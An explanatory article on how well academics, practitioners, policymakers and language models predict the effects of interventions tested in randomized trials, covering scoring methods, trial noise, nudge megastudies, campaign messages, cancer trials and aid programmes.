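# Can experts predict the effects of interventions, and what that means for AI governance

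## What a forecast of an effect is and how it is scored

An effect forecast predicts the difference an intervention makes, meaning the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Anyone who recommends a policy makes such a forecast, usually without writing it down. Over roughly the past decade, economists have asked people to write down their forecasts before a trial's results come out, and have then compared the forecasts with the results. The forecasts have come from academics, policymakers, students, skilled amateur forecasters and, lately, language models. Their accuracy matters for AI governance because people who argue for or against an AI safety law, or an AI company's own safety policy, also rely on effect forecasts and hardly ever have a trial to check them against.

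### Three questions about one programme

Suppose that 1,000 people have applied for a job training programme and the city has not yet decided whether to fund it. An event forecast is an estimate of how many of them will have work in a year, say 520. A conditional forecast is an estimate of how many will have work in a year if the city funds the programme, say 600. The city needs an effect forecast, which is an estimate of how many more will have work because of the programme, and this might be only 50.

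These numbers are consistent because the city may be more likely to fund training in a good year, when more applicants would find jobs anyway. Part of the gap between 520 and 600 would then come from the economy.

Y stands for "an applicant has work in a year" and X for "the city funds the programme". P means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that".

- Event forecast: P(Y) = 52%.
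- Conditional forecast: P(Y | X) = 60%.
- Effect forecast: P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)) = 55% − 50% = 5 percentage points.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that someone sets X from outside, so X no longer depends on whatever would normally determine it. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is a good sign of rain, but turning the needle to "low" by hand does not change the weather. According to *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) differ whenever X and Y share a cause that the forecaster has not accounted for. When the outcome is an amount, such as earnings, the same expressions use averages instead of probabilities.

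David Rhys Bernard, who collected forecasts of long-run trial results for a doctorate, calls event forecasts "state" forecasts and effect forecasts "impact" forecasts in a Manifund funding pitch, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*.

### What a randomized trial measures

Nobody can check a forecast of an intervention's effect on a single person. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years on the standard treatment but only one after a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn that she would have lived only one after the operation. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually cite Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) for it.

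Researchers can instead estimate the average effect, which equals the average outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the average outcome if no one did. They can estimate each of those averages from a different group of people, provided the groups are alike to begin with, and assigning people by chance makes them alike on average. Suppose 2,000 people apply for the course and the city holds a lottery for 1,000 places. A year later, 550 of the winners and 500 of the losers have work. The estimated average effect is 5 percentage points, though no one can tell which winners have work because of the course.

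The measured effect is an estimate, because a second lottery among the same people would have put a slightly different mix of applicants in each group. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is about 2.2 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true effect as small as 1 point or as large as 9.

To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies between people. For a yes-or-no outcome that half the people have, the SD is 50 percentage points, so the training programme's 5-point effect is 5/50, or 0.10 SD. A gain of $600 a year, where earnings have an SD of $6,000, is also 0.10 SD. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) cites an average effect of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development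 programmes.

### How a forecasting study runs

The same paper reports a pilot with three research teams that had large field experiments under way. Each team helped to write a short description of the setting, design and outcomes, and approved the survey. One team was testing whether home visits by community workers in Mozambique led more households to have someone tested for HIV. Forecasters read the description, which linked to the full research plan, saw the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the outcome in a comparison group, and then entered the effect they expected. For the home visits, 73 people gave an average forecast of 0.23 SD, which the team could compare with its own estimate once it had one.

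The survey's response format can affect forecasts, so a forecast that looks optimistic may partly reflect the range of the slider. DellaVigna and colleagues randomized parts of the survey across their 106 respondents. Whether the survey asked for percentage points or SD units made no difference, and neither did the size of the effect in a worked example. But people whose slider ran from −1 to +1 SD predicted an average effect of 0.21 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for people whose slider covered half that range.

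Researchers must also record the forecasts before anyone involved could know the answer, usually before the outcome data exist. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, ran their experiment first because they wanted to show forecasters the results of three of the 18 treatments as benchmarks. They had a research assistant monitor the data and did not look at the other 15 results until the academics' forecasts were in. A language model's training data may contain the results, so Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used trials whose findings first became public after each model's knowledge cutoff.

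When results arrive, someone has to match each one to the question the forecasters answered. This can be difficult because research plans are often vague about the exact outcome, group or date, and published papers do not report everything in the plan. Vivalt obtained 14,103 questions from the plans behind 39 papers and could match only 5,307 of them to a reported number.

Most of this work on human forecasts now uses one website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, which lists 150 studies, 76,313 predictions and 442 active forecasters. Researchers post a survey about a trial, and forecasters answer it, typically in five to fifteen minutes. Recent surveys have covered cash grants to small traders in Iraq, a mental health app in Mexico and the price of laptop repairs. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Eva Vivalt, of the University of Toronto,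 lead the platform. According to the platform's *FAQ*, it is free to use, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and an anonymous foundation fund it. Its organisers want independent estimates, so they chose not to make it a prediction market, where people see one another's guesses before making their own.

DellaVigna, Vivalt and Devin Pope, an economist at the University of Chicago, launched a trial version in October 2019. *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019) reports DellaVigna's complaint that whenever researchers present something new, a listener says "But we knew this already!", and would have said the same about the opposite result. A record of what people believed beforehand would show whether they did know. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019), published in the journal *Science*, gives this as the first of three reasons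 to collect forecasts. The second is that forecasts could make null results easier to publish. Journals seldom publish a finding of no effect, but such a finding is informative if experts had predicted a large effect. The third is that forecasts could help researchers choose what to test. A team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force, but only enough people to test three, could use forecasts to drop the least promising ideas, giving more weight to colleagues with a good forecasting record.

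A shared platform also helps keep researchers from overloading forecasters with requests. Each researcher wants as many forecasts as possible, but forecasters who get too many requests start to ignore them all, as Vivalt wrote when the platform opened to the public. The pilot suggested that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average. The platform has since recruited a paid panel, and a survey now typically draws about 50 responses, according to the platform's *Newsletters*. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages researchers whose studies it accepts before the results are in to post them there. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results.

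### Measures of accuracy

The table gives invented numbers for four ways of helping people into work. Ruth and Omar each forecast the effects in SD units, with an 80% range that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. They also each give the chance that a treatment's effect exceeds 0.12 SD, the level above which we assume it pays for itself.

| Treatment | Result | Ruth's forecast (80% range) | Ruth's chance of more than 0.12 | Omar's forecast (80% range) | Omar's chance of more than 0.12 |
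|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 0.00 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 40% | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | 20% |
| Classroom course | 0.04 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 80% | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 30% |
| Personal coaching | 0.10 | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) | 95% | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | 5% |
| Wage subsidy | 0.14 | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) | 99% | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) | 40% |

**Absolute error** is the distance between the forecast and the result, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. Ruth's averages 0.18 SD and Omar's 0.05 SD. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* page ranks people on this measure once they have made at least ten scored forecasts across five studies.

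**Squared error** multiplies each distance by itself before averaging, so large misses dominate. Ruth's average is 0.0358, nearly half of it from the wage subsidy, and Omar's is 0.0026. Researchers like to base payments on squared error because a forecaster can expect the lowest score by reporting the average of what she expects. DellaVigna and Pope offered randomly drawn experts $1,000 minus a penalty based on their squared error.

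**Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with results. It does not show whether the forecasts are all too high or too spread out. Ruth scores almost exactly 1, and Omar scores 0.33. **Rank-order correlation** uses only the order of the treatments. Ruth scores 1 because she has the order right, and Omar scores 0.4 because he put coaching last when it came second.

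Ruth ranks the treatments perfectly but gets the size of every effect wrong. Her average absolute error is larger than the 0.07 that a benchmark forecast of zero for every treatment would have. Whether this matters depends on the council's decision. If it can afford two treatments and wants the best two, it should use Ruth's forecasts, because Omar's would wrongly put the classroom course ahead of coaching. If it wants to fund every treatment that pays for itself, Ruth's forecasts would lead it to buy three, of which only the subsidy is worth the money. Omar's central forecasts would lead it to buy none.

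Forecasters can rank interventions accurately and still misjudge how large the outcomes will be. DellaVigna and Pope asked academics and online workers to predict how hard other online workers would try at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The workers' average forecast had a rank-order correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. But the workers tended to underestimate effort across the incentives, and their absolute errors were much larger than the academics'.

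**Interval coverage** is the share of results that fall inside the stated ranges. None of Ruth's four ranges contains the result, while three of Omar's do, which is as close to 80% as four questions allow. Coverage should be considered together with width, because anyone can capture nearly every result by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

**The Brier score** is for probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Only the wage subsidy had an effect above 0.12 SD, so the high probabilities Ruth gave for the course and coaching raised her score to 0.43, while Omar scores 0.12.

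A related measure, the log score, rewards a forecaster for the probability she placed on the result that occurred. Bernard reports on the Manifund page that forecasters with strong track records beat academics on the log score, but the two groups' absolute errors did not differ significantly. The forecasters were better at judging the range of likely effects, but no better at picking the middle of that range.

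### Why the trial's own error counts against the forecaster

Every score above treats the trial's result as the truth, and it is the truth plus some luck. Call the forecast f, the true effect τ, and the luck e, so that the trial reports τ + e. The squared error is then (f − τ − e)². Because the luck averages zero and has nothing to do with the forecast, the average of that expression is

(f − τ)² + SE²,

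where SE is the trial's standard error. The first part is the forecaster's own error. The second is a charge that everyone pays, including someone who knows the true effect exactly.

The charge can be most of the bill. If each treatment in the table had 1,000 people, and so did its comparison group, SE² would be about 0.002. Take that from Omar's 0.0026 and only 0.0006 remains. Ruth's 0.0358 barely changes. On the raw scores she looks about 14 times worse than Omar; after the correction she looks more than 50 times worse. Noise in the trial does not favour either of them, but it makes good and bad forecasters look more alike, and it makes forecasts of small trials look worse than forecasts of large ones. (With only four questions the correction is itself rough, and can even push a score below zero.)

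Vivalt applies this subtraction to each question and gives each paper equal weight. On 538 questions with a known standard error, it lowers the average squared error of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so nearly two-fifths of the model's apparent error came from error in the trials' results.

Noise in the reported results also lowers correlation, since even perfect knowledge of the true effects would not correlate perfectly with noisy results. It lowers coverage too if a forecaster gives a range for the true effect and the scorer checks it against the reported one, so Vivalt instructed the models to allow for sampling variability in their ranges. A forecaster who did not allow for it would look overconfident, even with a sound view of the treatment.

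## How well academics predict trial results

The average of several academics' forecasts usually helps predict which treatments will have larger effects, but it tends to overestimate how large the effects will be. A single academic's forecast is much less reliable. In three studies, predicting no effect was more accurate than the typical behavioural scientist's forecast. The studies asked different questions and scored the answers in different ways, which explains much of the difference between the encouraging and discouraging results.

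### Forecasts of effort in a typing task

Nearly 10,000 online workers took part in the experiment behind DellaVigna and Pope's forecasts, about 550 in each treatment. They had ten minutes to press "a" and "b" in turn and scored a point for each pair. Everyone earned $1 for taking part. The treatments differed in one paragraph of the instructions. Depending on that paragraph, a worker might earn a bonus for every 100 points, earn money for the Red Cross, wait two weeks for the bonus or see a comparison with other workers.

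DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 economists and psychologists, most of them found through conferences on behavioural research, and 208 forecast the average score in all 15 treatments. For reference, the forecasters were given the average scores of workers who got no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points. Because they knew the score without a bonus, subtracting it from any forecast gives the effect they expected.

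The average of the 208 forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It missed by 93 points on average, about 5% of the typical score, and by more than 200 points only once, for a treatment with very low pay. It put the six treatments that offered workers no money for themselves in the right order. But it underestimated the differences between treatments, with forecasts only about 53 points apart for every 100 points between actual scores.

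An error of 5%, or 93 points on a typical score of about 1,900, can be far larger than a treatment's effect. In one example from *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), which reanalysed the same forecasts, workers who earned 1 cent per 100 points scored 2,029 on average, and workers who had to wait two weeks for the same money scored 2,004. The delay lowered scores by 25 points, but the economists had forecast a drop of 71. They predicted the score to within about 2% but overestimated the effect nearly threefold. Across the psychological influences that Bowen examined, they overestimated the effect by 67 points on average.

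### Why an average beats most individuals

The typical academic's forecast missed by 169 points. The average of all 208 academics' forecasts missed by 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. Averaging the forecasts of a small group gives most of this benefit. When DellaVigna and Pope drew random groups of academics, the groups' averages missed by 114 points for groups of five and 99 points for groups of 20.

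To see why, suppose that each forecaster's error has two parts. Everyone shares one part, b. The other part belongs to the individual, averages zero and has a variance of s². If the individual parts are independent of one another, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n.

Averaging five forecasters therefore removes 80% of the individual part of the error, and averaging 20 removes 95%. DellaVigna and Pope's figures use absolute error but show a similar pattern. Going from one academic to all 208 reduced the error by 76 points, while going from one to five reduced it by 55 and going from one to 20 reduced it by 70. Adding forecasters does not reduce b, so if all the academics have read the same misleading papers, asking more of them will not help.

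Over the 15 treatments, the academics' average forecast was more accurate than almost any individual academic's. An average of 37% of academics came closer to the result on each treatment, but they were largely different people each time.

### Which academics forecast best

DellaVigna and Pope tested most of the obvious ways to identify accurate forecasters, which would help a city that can ask only one or two people, but none of them worked.

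- **Rank.** Full and associate professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. PhD students did as well as assistant professors.
- **Citations.** The least-cited third of the academics had the best forecasts.
- **Field.** Behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists, or over psychologists.
- **Work on the topic.** An academic who had published on, say, delayed rewards did no better on the treatments with delayed pay. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 8 points, or 5% of the typical error.
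- **Knowledge of the setting.** About half the academics had used the same pool of online workers in their own research, and they were no more accurate than the other half.

DellaVigna and Pope checked whether senior and highly cited academics had been too busy to think about the survey, and found that they did not appear to rush it. The academics themselves had expected the most-cited group to forecast best.

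A person's accuracy on one question helped predict their accuracy on the others. DellaVigna and Pope used a treatment with a simple cash incentive as a test question. Among students and online workers, someone who came 100 points closer on that question came about 30 points closer on the rest. Among academics the gain was only 9 points, so the test was less useful for picking out the accurate ones. DellaVigna and Pope used this test and other signs of care to select the top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, whose errors were 15% smaller than the academics' on treatments not used to select them.

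Academic training helped forecasters predict the overall level of the scores. A quarter of the online workers expected an average score at least 200 points too low, while almost no academics did, although both groups had seen the same three reference scores. Training did not help forecasters rank the interventions, and a typical individual in any group had a rank-order correlation of about 0.4 with the results. Someone who only wants to drop the weakest of several options could therefore poll people who are much easier to recruit than professors.

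### The first 100 projects on the prediction platform

One typing task is limited evidence about forecasting in general. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024, on subjects as different as tax compliance, teacher training and cash transfers. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts. Vivalt (2025), announcing the paper, counted 1,482 key questions, and the platform reports more than 4,700 forecasters.

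DellaVigna and Vivalt compared forecasts with results in the 66 projects that had both. They found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, but that the average forecast is "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Both can be true, as with the invented forecaster Ruth, who ranked four job programmes perfectly but overestimated every effect.

Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, though DellaVigna and Vivalt described the difference as slight in the first version of the abstract. Expertise in the field of the study again made no difference. A paid panel that answers most of the platform's surveys did better than other users, but people outside the panel who returned often did no better, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the panel's accuracy. The panel may attract more careful people, or the payment may make them more careful. Forecasters who were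 accurate on one study also tended to be accurate on others, while those who reported more confidence were less accurate.

Other studies have also found that forecasts are informative but biased. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. They were least accurate about Democrats, because they expected the messages to have larger effects on them when the messages actually had little effect.

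Forecasts can also correlate highly with results and still be wrong about the effect under study. *Can large language models help predict results* describes 119 researchers who forecast effect sizes for a large set of experiments on how people judge men and women who express anger. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The researchers expected people to penalise angry women and to see women as less competent than men, but neither bias reliably appeared.

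### Gym visits, flu shots and nudges

Forecasters have done much worse on some large trials of "nudges", which are small changes in wording, timing or presentation meant to change behaviour without forbidding anything. Several of these trials were megastudies, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once, on one group of people, with one objective outcome.

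In a 2021 megastudy, Milkman and colleagues assigned about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to either one of 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards or a comparison group. The comparison group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Twenty-four of the programmes increased weekly visits by a statistically significant amount, between 0.14 and 0.40. According to Collins's *Megastudy scepticism* (2022), professors of public health, practitioners and laypeople all predicted effects about ten times as large as the real ones.

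Collins lists the forecasts for four programmes that texted members quiz questions about how many Americans exercise. The professors expected these programmes to add 2.7 to 3.3 visits a week, which would have roughly tripled attendance. The best of the four added 0.35 visits, and attendance in the worst was slightly lower than in the comparison group.

In a later megastudy, nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers received one of 22 sets of text messages about flu shots, or no message. Every set raised vaccination, by 2.1 percentage points on average. Collins reports that laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, while the forecasts of scientists who had designed the messages had no correlation. Neither group picked out the best message, which told customers that a flu shot was "waiting for you".

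Two accounts of the scientists' flu forecasts conflict. Collins reports that the scientists underestimated the average gain by about a quarter. Bowen reports that 24 professors and graduate students predicted an average gain of 4.5 points, more than twice the actual gain. With so few people, one or two extreme answers can change the average a lot, and Bowen's 95% range for the overestimate is 0.3 to 5.9 points. The flu study is therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction.

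The evidence on nudges in government is firmer. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomized trials by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges in public services. They asked 237 behavioural scientists from universities, government and non-profits to forecast 14 of the trials, chosen at random. By Bowen's calculation, the forecasters expected the average nudge to raise the share of people who took the desired action by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.61 points. Forecasters who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the increase by 2.2 points.

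Bowen compared these forecasts with the benchmark forecast of zero for every treatment. The table gives the results, with average squared error in the last two columns.

| Study | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Error of individual forecasts | Error of always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks | 6.02 | 0.03 |
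| Flu-shot messages | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 points | 2.1 points | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge-unit trials | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 points | 1.61 points | 54.59 | 7.48 |

Predicting zero was far more accurate in all three comparisons. These scores are for individuals, though, and an average of their forecasts might have done better. Bowen's figures allow a partial check, because the squared error of an average forecast can never be smaller than the square of its average bias.

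For the nudge units, the bias was 3.37 points, or 11.4 when squared. Averaging the forecasts could have removed up to four-fifths of the individual error of 54.59, but the remaining error would still have been at least 11.4, which is worse than the score for predicting zero effect. For the gym programmes, the squared bias was 5.4, so the forecasters shared nearly all of the error and averaging would barely have reduced it. For the flu messages, the squared bias was 5.8, too close to the 4.80 for predicting zero effect to tell whether averaged forecasts could have done better.

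A forecast can be less accurate than a guess of zero and still be useful. Ruth ranked the effects perfectly, but her forecasts were also less accurate than zero, because zero is closer to a positive effect than any forecast more than twice that effect. Zero is also harder to beat for nudges, whose effects are mostly small, than for economic programmes in general. Language models beat it comfortably on those programmes in Vivalt's tests.

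Poor predictions aren't limited to nudge studies. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collected 104 papers with forecasts from more than 41,000 people. It tested whether each result was consistent with a true effect of zero, and whether it was consistent with the average forecast. The results contradicted the average forecast more often than they contradicted zero.

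### Why the verdicts differ

The differences between treatments were clearer in the typing task than in the gym study. Average typing scores ran from about 1,500 points with no bonus to about 2,200 with 10 cents per 100 points, and the experiment measured each average to within a few dozen points. A forecaster could see that 10 cents would motivate people more than a thank-you. The gym programmes' effects ranged from −0.03 to 0.40 visits a week, and Collins calculates that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits or more. Most of the programmes may have been about equally good, in which case the order of the results was mostly luck.

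How far this noise lowers a forecaster's correlation depends on how much the true effects vary. If V is their variance and SE is the standard error of each estimate, a person who knew every true effect exactly would have an expected correlation of roughly

√(V / (V + SE²)).

If the gym programmes' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.05 visits and each estimate had a standard error of 0.10 visits, the forecasts of someone who knew every true effect would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the estimates.

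The gym forecasts were noisy too. Each forecaster saw three of the 53 programmes, so each programme had about nine forecasts from professors and five from practitioners. No forecaster compared all four exercise quizzes, and only nine saw even two. Collins argues that it is too early to conclude from this study that experts cannot rank interventions. These limits do not affect the overestimate, which appears in the average over all the programmes.

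The way organisers choose treatments can make ranking even harder. Duckworth and Milkman explain that the leaders of the flu study chose nine designs from more than 30, partly based on how much impact they expected each to have. If those expectations were at all accurate, the leaders had already removed the weak designs that other forecasters could most easily have spotted.

**Whether forecasters saw reference results.** The academics in the typing study knew how workers performed with no bonus, a 1-cent bonus and a 10-cent bonus. To test how much those three results helped, Bowen drew straight lines between them and forecast each treatment from its expected bonus alone. This method, which ignores psychology, had an average squared error of 49,865, against 49,884 for individual economists. A version that assumed people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves had an error of 34,639,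 although its advantage over the economists was not statistically significant.

So the individual economists added little to the reference results, at least on this measure. The average of their predictions probably did add something, because its typical error was only slightly more than half an individual's. That should be small enough to beat both versions of the line.

Bowen's analysis also suggests why the academics' predictions were least accurate for very low pay. They overestimated "crowding out", where a tiny payment can put people off a task they would have done for nothing. Academics who know about a famous effect may expect it too often.

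**Scoring forecasts of outcomes, effects or ranks.** Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many were returned. Economists had forecast the return rates.

| Money in the wallet | Forecast return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| About $13 | 69% | 57% |
| About $94 | 66% | 66% |

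The economists predicted the return rate for the fullest wallet exactly. However, their forecasts implied that adding $94 would lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, but the money actually raised it by 27. An accurate forecast of one outcome is little help in estimating the effect unless the forecast of the other outcome is accurate too.

Choosing the better of two policies is easier for forecasters because they only need to get the order right. Evans and colleagues paired policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked how often the forecasts favoured the one that did better. Some ways of combining the forecasts beat a coin toss, a modest success that depended on the method used.

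Academics learn about interventions largely from journals, which are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and this can inflate their forecasts. Suppose that a certain kind of reminder truly raises take-up by 1.6 percentage points and that many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must then be at least 3.9 points to count as a significant increase. About one trial in eight will reach that level by luck, and the average estimate in those trials will be 4.9 points. An academic who read only those trials, and believed them, would forecast about 5 points for the next one.

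The standard error in this example is invented, but 1.6 points is close to what the nudge units found, and 5 points is close to what the forecasters expected. DellaVigna and Linos also compared the nudge units' trials with those in academic journals and found much larger effects in the journals. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because academics and government agencies test different nudges in different places. Whatever the cause, forecasters who start from the journal results will start with too high an estimate for the nudge units' trials.

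Published findings in other fields also often fail to hold up. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports on a project that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Academics know that many findings fail, but they seem to underestimate how many. Bowen examined 76 psychologists' forecasts of whether 44 published findings would hold up in new experiments. On average, they gave a finding a 54% chance, while the results implied about 32%.

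Averaging forecasts does not remove the error caused by selective publication, because colleagues who read the same journals will all be too optimistic. Their agreement may make their forecasts look more reliable than they are.

### What to assume about an average academic forecast

Suppose a city has forecasts from ten academics for several treatments and no other information. It can reasonably expect the treatments with much higher average forecasts to do better if the treatments differ in substance, as a large cash bonus differs from a friendly letter. If the treatments are all versions of the same text message, the city should give little weight to the order of the forecasts. Asking more than about 20 academics would add very little accuracy. The city has no reason to give extra weight to the professor with the most citations or the most papers on the subject, but it has better reason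 to do so for someone with a record of accurate forecasts.

The city should also expect smaller effects than academics forecast, especially for messages, reminders and other light interventions. In Bowen's figures, the average result was about half the average forecast for the flu messages, a third for the nudge units and a fifteenth for the gym programmes, so no single correction would have suited all three. If a treatment is worth its cost only if its effect is as large as the academics forecast, the city should probably test it before paying for it.

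The city has less evidence about laws. Duckworth and Milkman point out that researchers can assign people to different messages and incentives more easily than to different laws and policies. Most scored forecasts are therefore about interventions that a researcher can give to some people and not others.

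## How well practitioners and policymakers predict trial results

In the studies that have tested this, practical experience of running programmes, treating patients or writing campaign messages added little to people's ability to predict what works. Political professionals did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade people, and officials in Sierra Leone expected more from an aid programme than it delivered. Cancer specialists did somewhat better, but on an easier kind of question.

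### Political professionals and campaign messages

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, including student debt and border security. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of people supported legal marijuana. The team then ran a survey experiment with 23,167 people (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They randomly assigned each person to read messages on three issues or none, then asked everyone for their opinions. They used the resulting 67,215 observations to estimate how much each message changed opinion.

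The team then collected 22,763 predictions of those effects from 1,524 practitioners at campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 63,442 from 21,247 laypeople. Of the practitioners, 91% said they worked directly on messaging.

Practitioners and laypeople both predicted barely better than random guessing. The researchers also adjusted for laypeople's tendency to overestimate how easily other people are persuaded. Suppose that two messages move opinion by 1 and 3 percentage points. A practitioner predicts 3 and 1, and a layperson predicts 13 and 11. The practitioner's errors are much smaller, but both people have the messages in the wrong order, and subtracting 10 points from the layperson's forecasts makes them identical to the practitioner's. After the researchers' adjustment, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than laypeople. Highly experienced practitioners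 and those who called themselves experts on an issue did no better.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, practitioners forecast the effects of mask messages better than laypeople did, but this may just be because the laypeople overestimated the effects by more.

Predictions in the campaign study probably looked somewhat worse than they were because the results were noisy. The study had 67,215 observations across 172 messages, or fewer than 400 readers per message, even before setting aside the comparison group. With 400 readers, the standard error of a message's effect is about 0.05 SD, unless the researchers could reduce it by using what they already knew about each person. That is large if the messages' true effects are close together. This noise could hide a small advantage for practitioners, but probably not a large one.

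The true effects of campaign messages do seem to be similar. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed campaigns' own tests of 617 advertisements and found that the effects varied little. Common theories of persuasion barely predicted which advertisements worked best, so even a professional who knew them all would have had little basis for choosing. Kalla advises campaigns to test messages in survey experiments, as some already do, rather than trust their instincts.

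### Cancer specialists and clinical trials

In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues asked 148 specialists in breast cancer and blood cancers for the probability that trials would succeed, and collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Some of the specialists, chosen at random, first took a brief training module that gave them feedback. The two groups had Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.21, so the training did not help, but both did better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

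A score of 0.21 shows modest skill at best. Someone who is 70% confident every time, and right 70% of the time, scores 0.21. Always saying 50% is also an easy benchmark to beat, because a forecaster may know roughly how often such trials succeed. If 40% of them do, a person who says 40% every time scores 0.24. If only 30% do, a person who knows nothing about any particular drug can match the specialists' 0.21 by saying 30% every time.

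Forecasting whether a trial will succeed is also easier than forecasting the size of an effect, because the forecaster only has to judge whether the effect will be above the threshold for success. Suppose a new drug adds three months of life and its trial is large enough to detect this. One specialist expects three months and another expects twelve, but both say they are 90% sure the trial will succeed. When it does, both get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the researchers had asked how many months the drug adds, the second specialist would have been off by nine.

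When the true effect is close to that line, chance decides the trial's outcome, and even someone who knew exactly how well the drug works could do no better than predict 50%. No forecaster could therefore have scored zero on the 25 trials.

The doctors predicted whether a cancer treatment would pass a test, while the campaigners predicted how much each of many similar messages would change people's minds. Because the tasks differed, the cancer results do not show that doctors understand their treatments better than campaigners understand their messages.

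### Officials and aid programmes

Government officials often have to decide whether to fund a programme before anyone has tried it in their country. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or "policy practitioners" (staff of the development banks and aid agencies).

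Policymakers, researchers and aid staff each imagined a programme that gave families cash or gave children school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. Policymakers expected the largest effects and researchers the smallest, with aid staff in between. Policymakers also gave narrower ranges than researchers, although they knew less about this kind of programme.

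The policymakers were more optimistic than the researchers, but they may not have been wrong. The programmes were imaginary, so there were no results to check the guesses against. Vivalt and Coville used the nearest substitute, 36 studies of real programmes that pay families on conditions such as school attendance. Among estimates between 0 and 10 points, the average gain in enrolment was 4.4 points, and the policymakers' best guesses were spread much like those estimates. The researchers may have been too cautious. Or the comparison may make the policymakers' guesses look more realistic than they were, because leaving out estimates below zero raises the average.

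The policymakers' narrow ranges are harder to justify, because the real estimates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An official who was sure of an effect to within about a point was probably overconfident, even if officials' guesses as a group had about the right spread.

*Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a programme that Sierra Leone's government began in 2005. Half of 236 communities, chosen at random, each received about $5,000 for small projects such as latrines and community centres, and about six months of help from facilitators. The facilitators helped each village set up a development committee that had to include women and young men. The programme aimed to improve local infrastructure and make village decisions more democratic.

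Eleven years after the launch, the researchers returned to all 236 communities. GoBifo had raised a combined measure of 30 outcomes for projects, infrastructure and economic activity by 0.204 SD. The average gain across 63 measures of institutions, such as trust and participation in meetings, was only 0.059 SD.

In 2016 and 2017, the researchers also collected forecasts from 126 people who knew this type of aid. They included practitioners in Sierra Leone and at bodies such as the World Bank, as well as economists, political scientists and their graduate students. The forecasts varied widely, especially those about institutions. Sierra Leonean policymakers were consistently more optimistic than the others, and too optimistic compared with the results. The academics were pessimistic overall.

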